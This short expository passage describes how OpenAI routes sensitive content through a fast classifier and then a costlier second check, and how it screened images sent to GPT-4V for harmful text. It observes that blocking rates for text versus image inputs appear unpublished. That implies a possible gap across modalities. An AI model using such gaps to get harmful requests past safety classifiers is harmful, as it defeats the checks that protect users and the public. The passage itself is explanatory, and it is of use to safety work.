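OpenAI has described a system in which a fast classifier detects content on sensitive subjects such as biology and sends it to a second check that uses more compute. OpenAI also checked images sent to GPT-4V for harmful text. Neither company appears to have published how often its current classifiers block the same harmful requests when users send them as text and as images.
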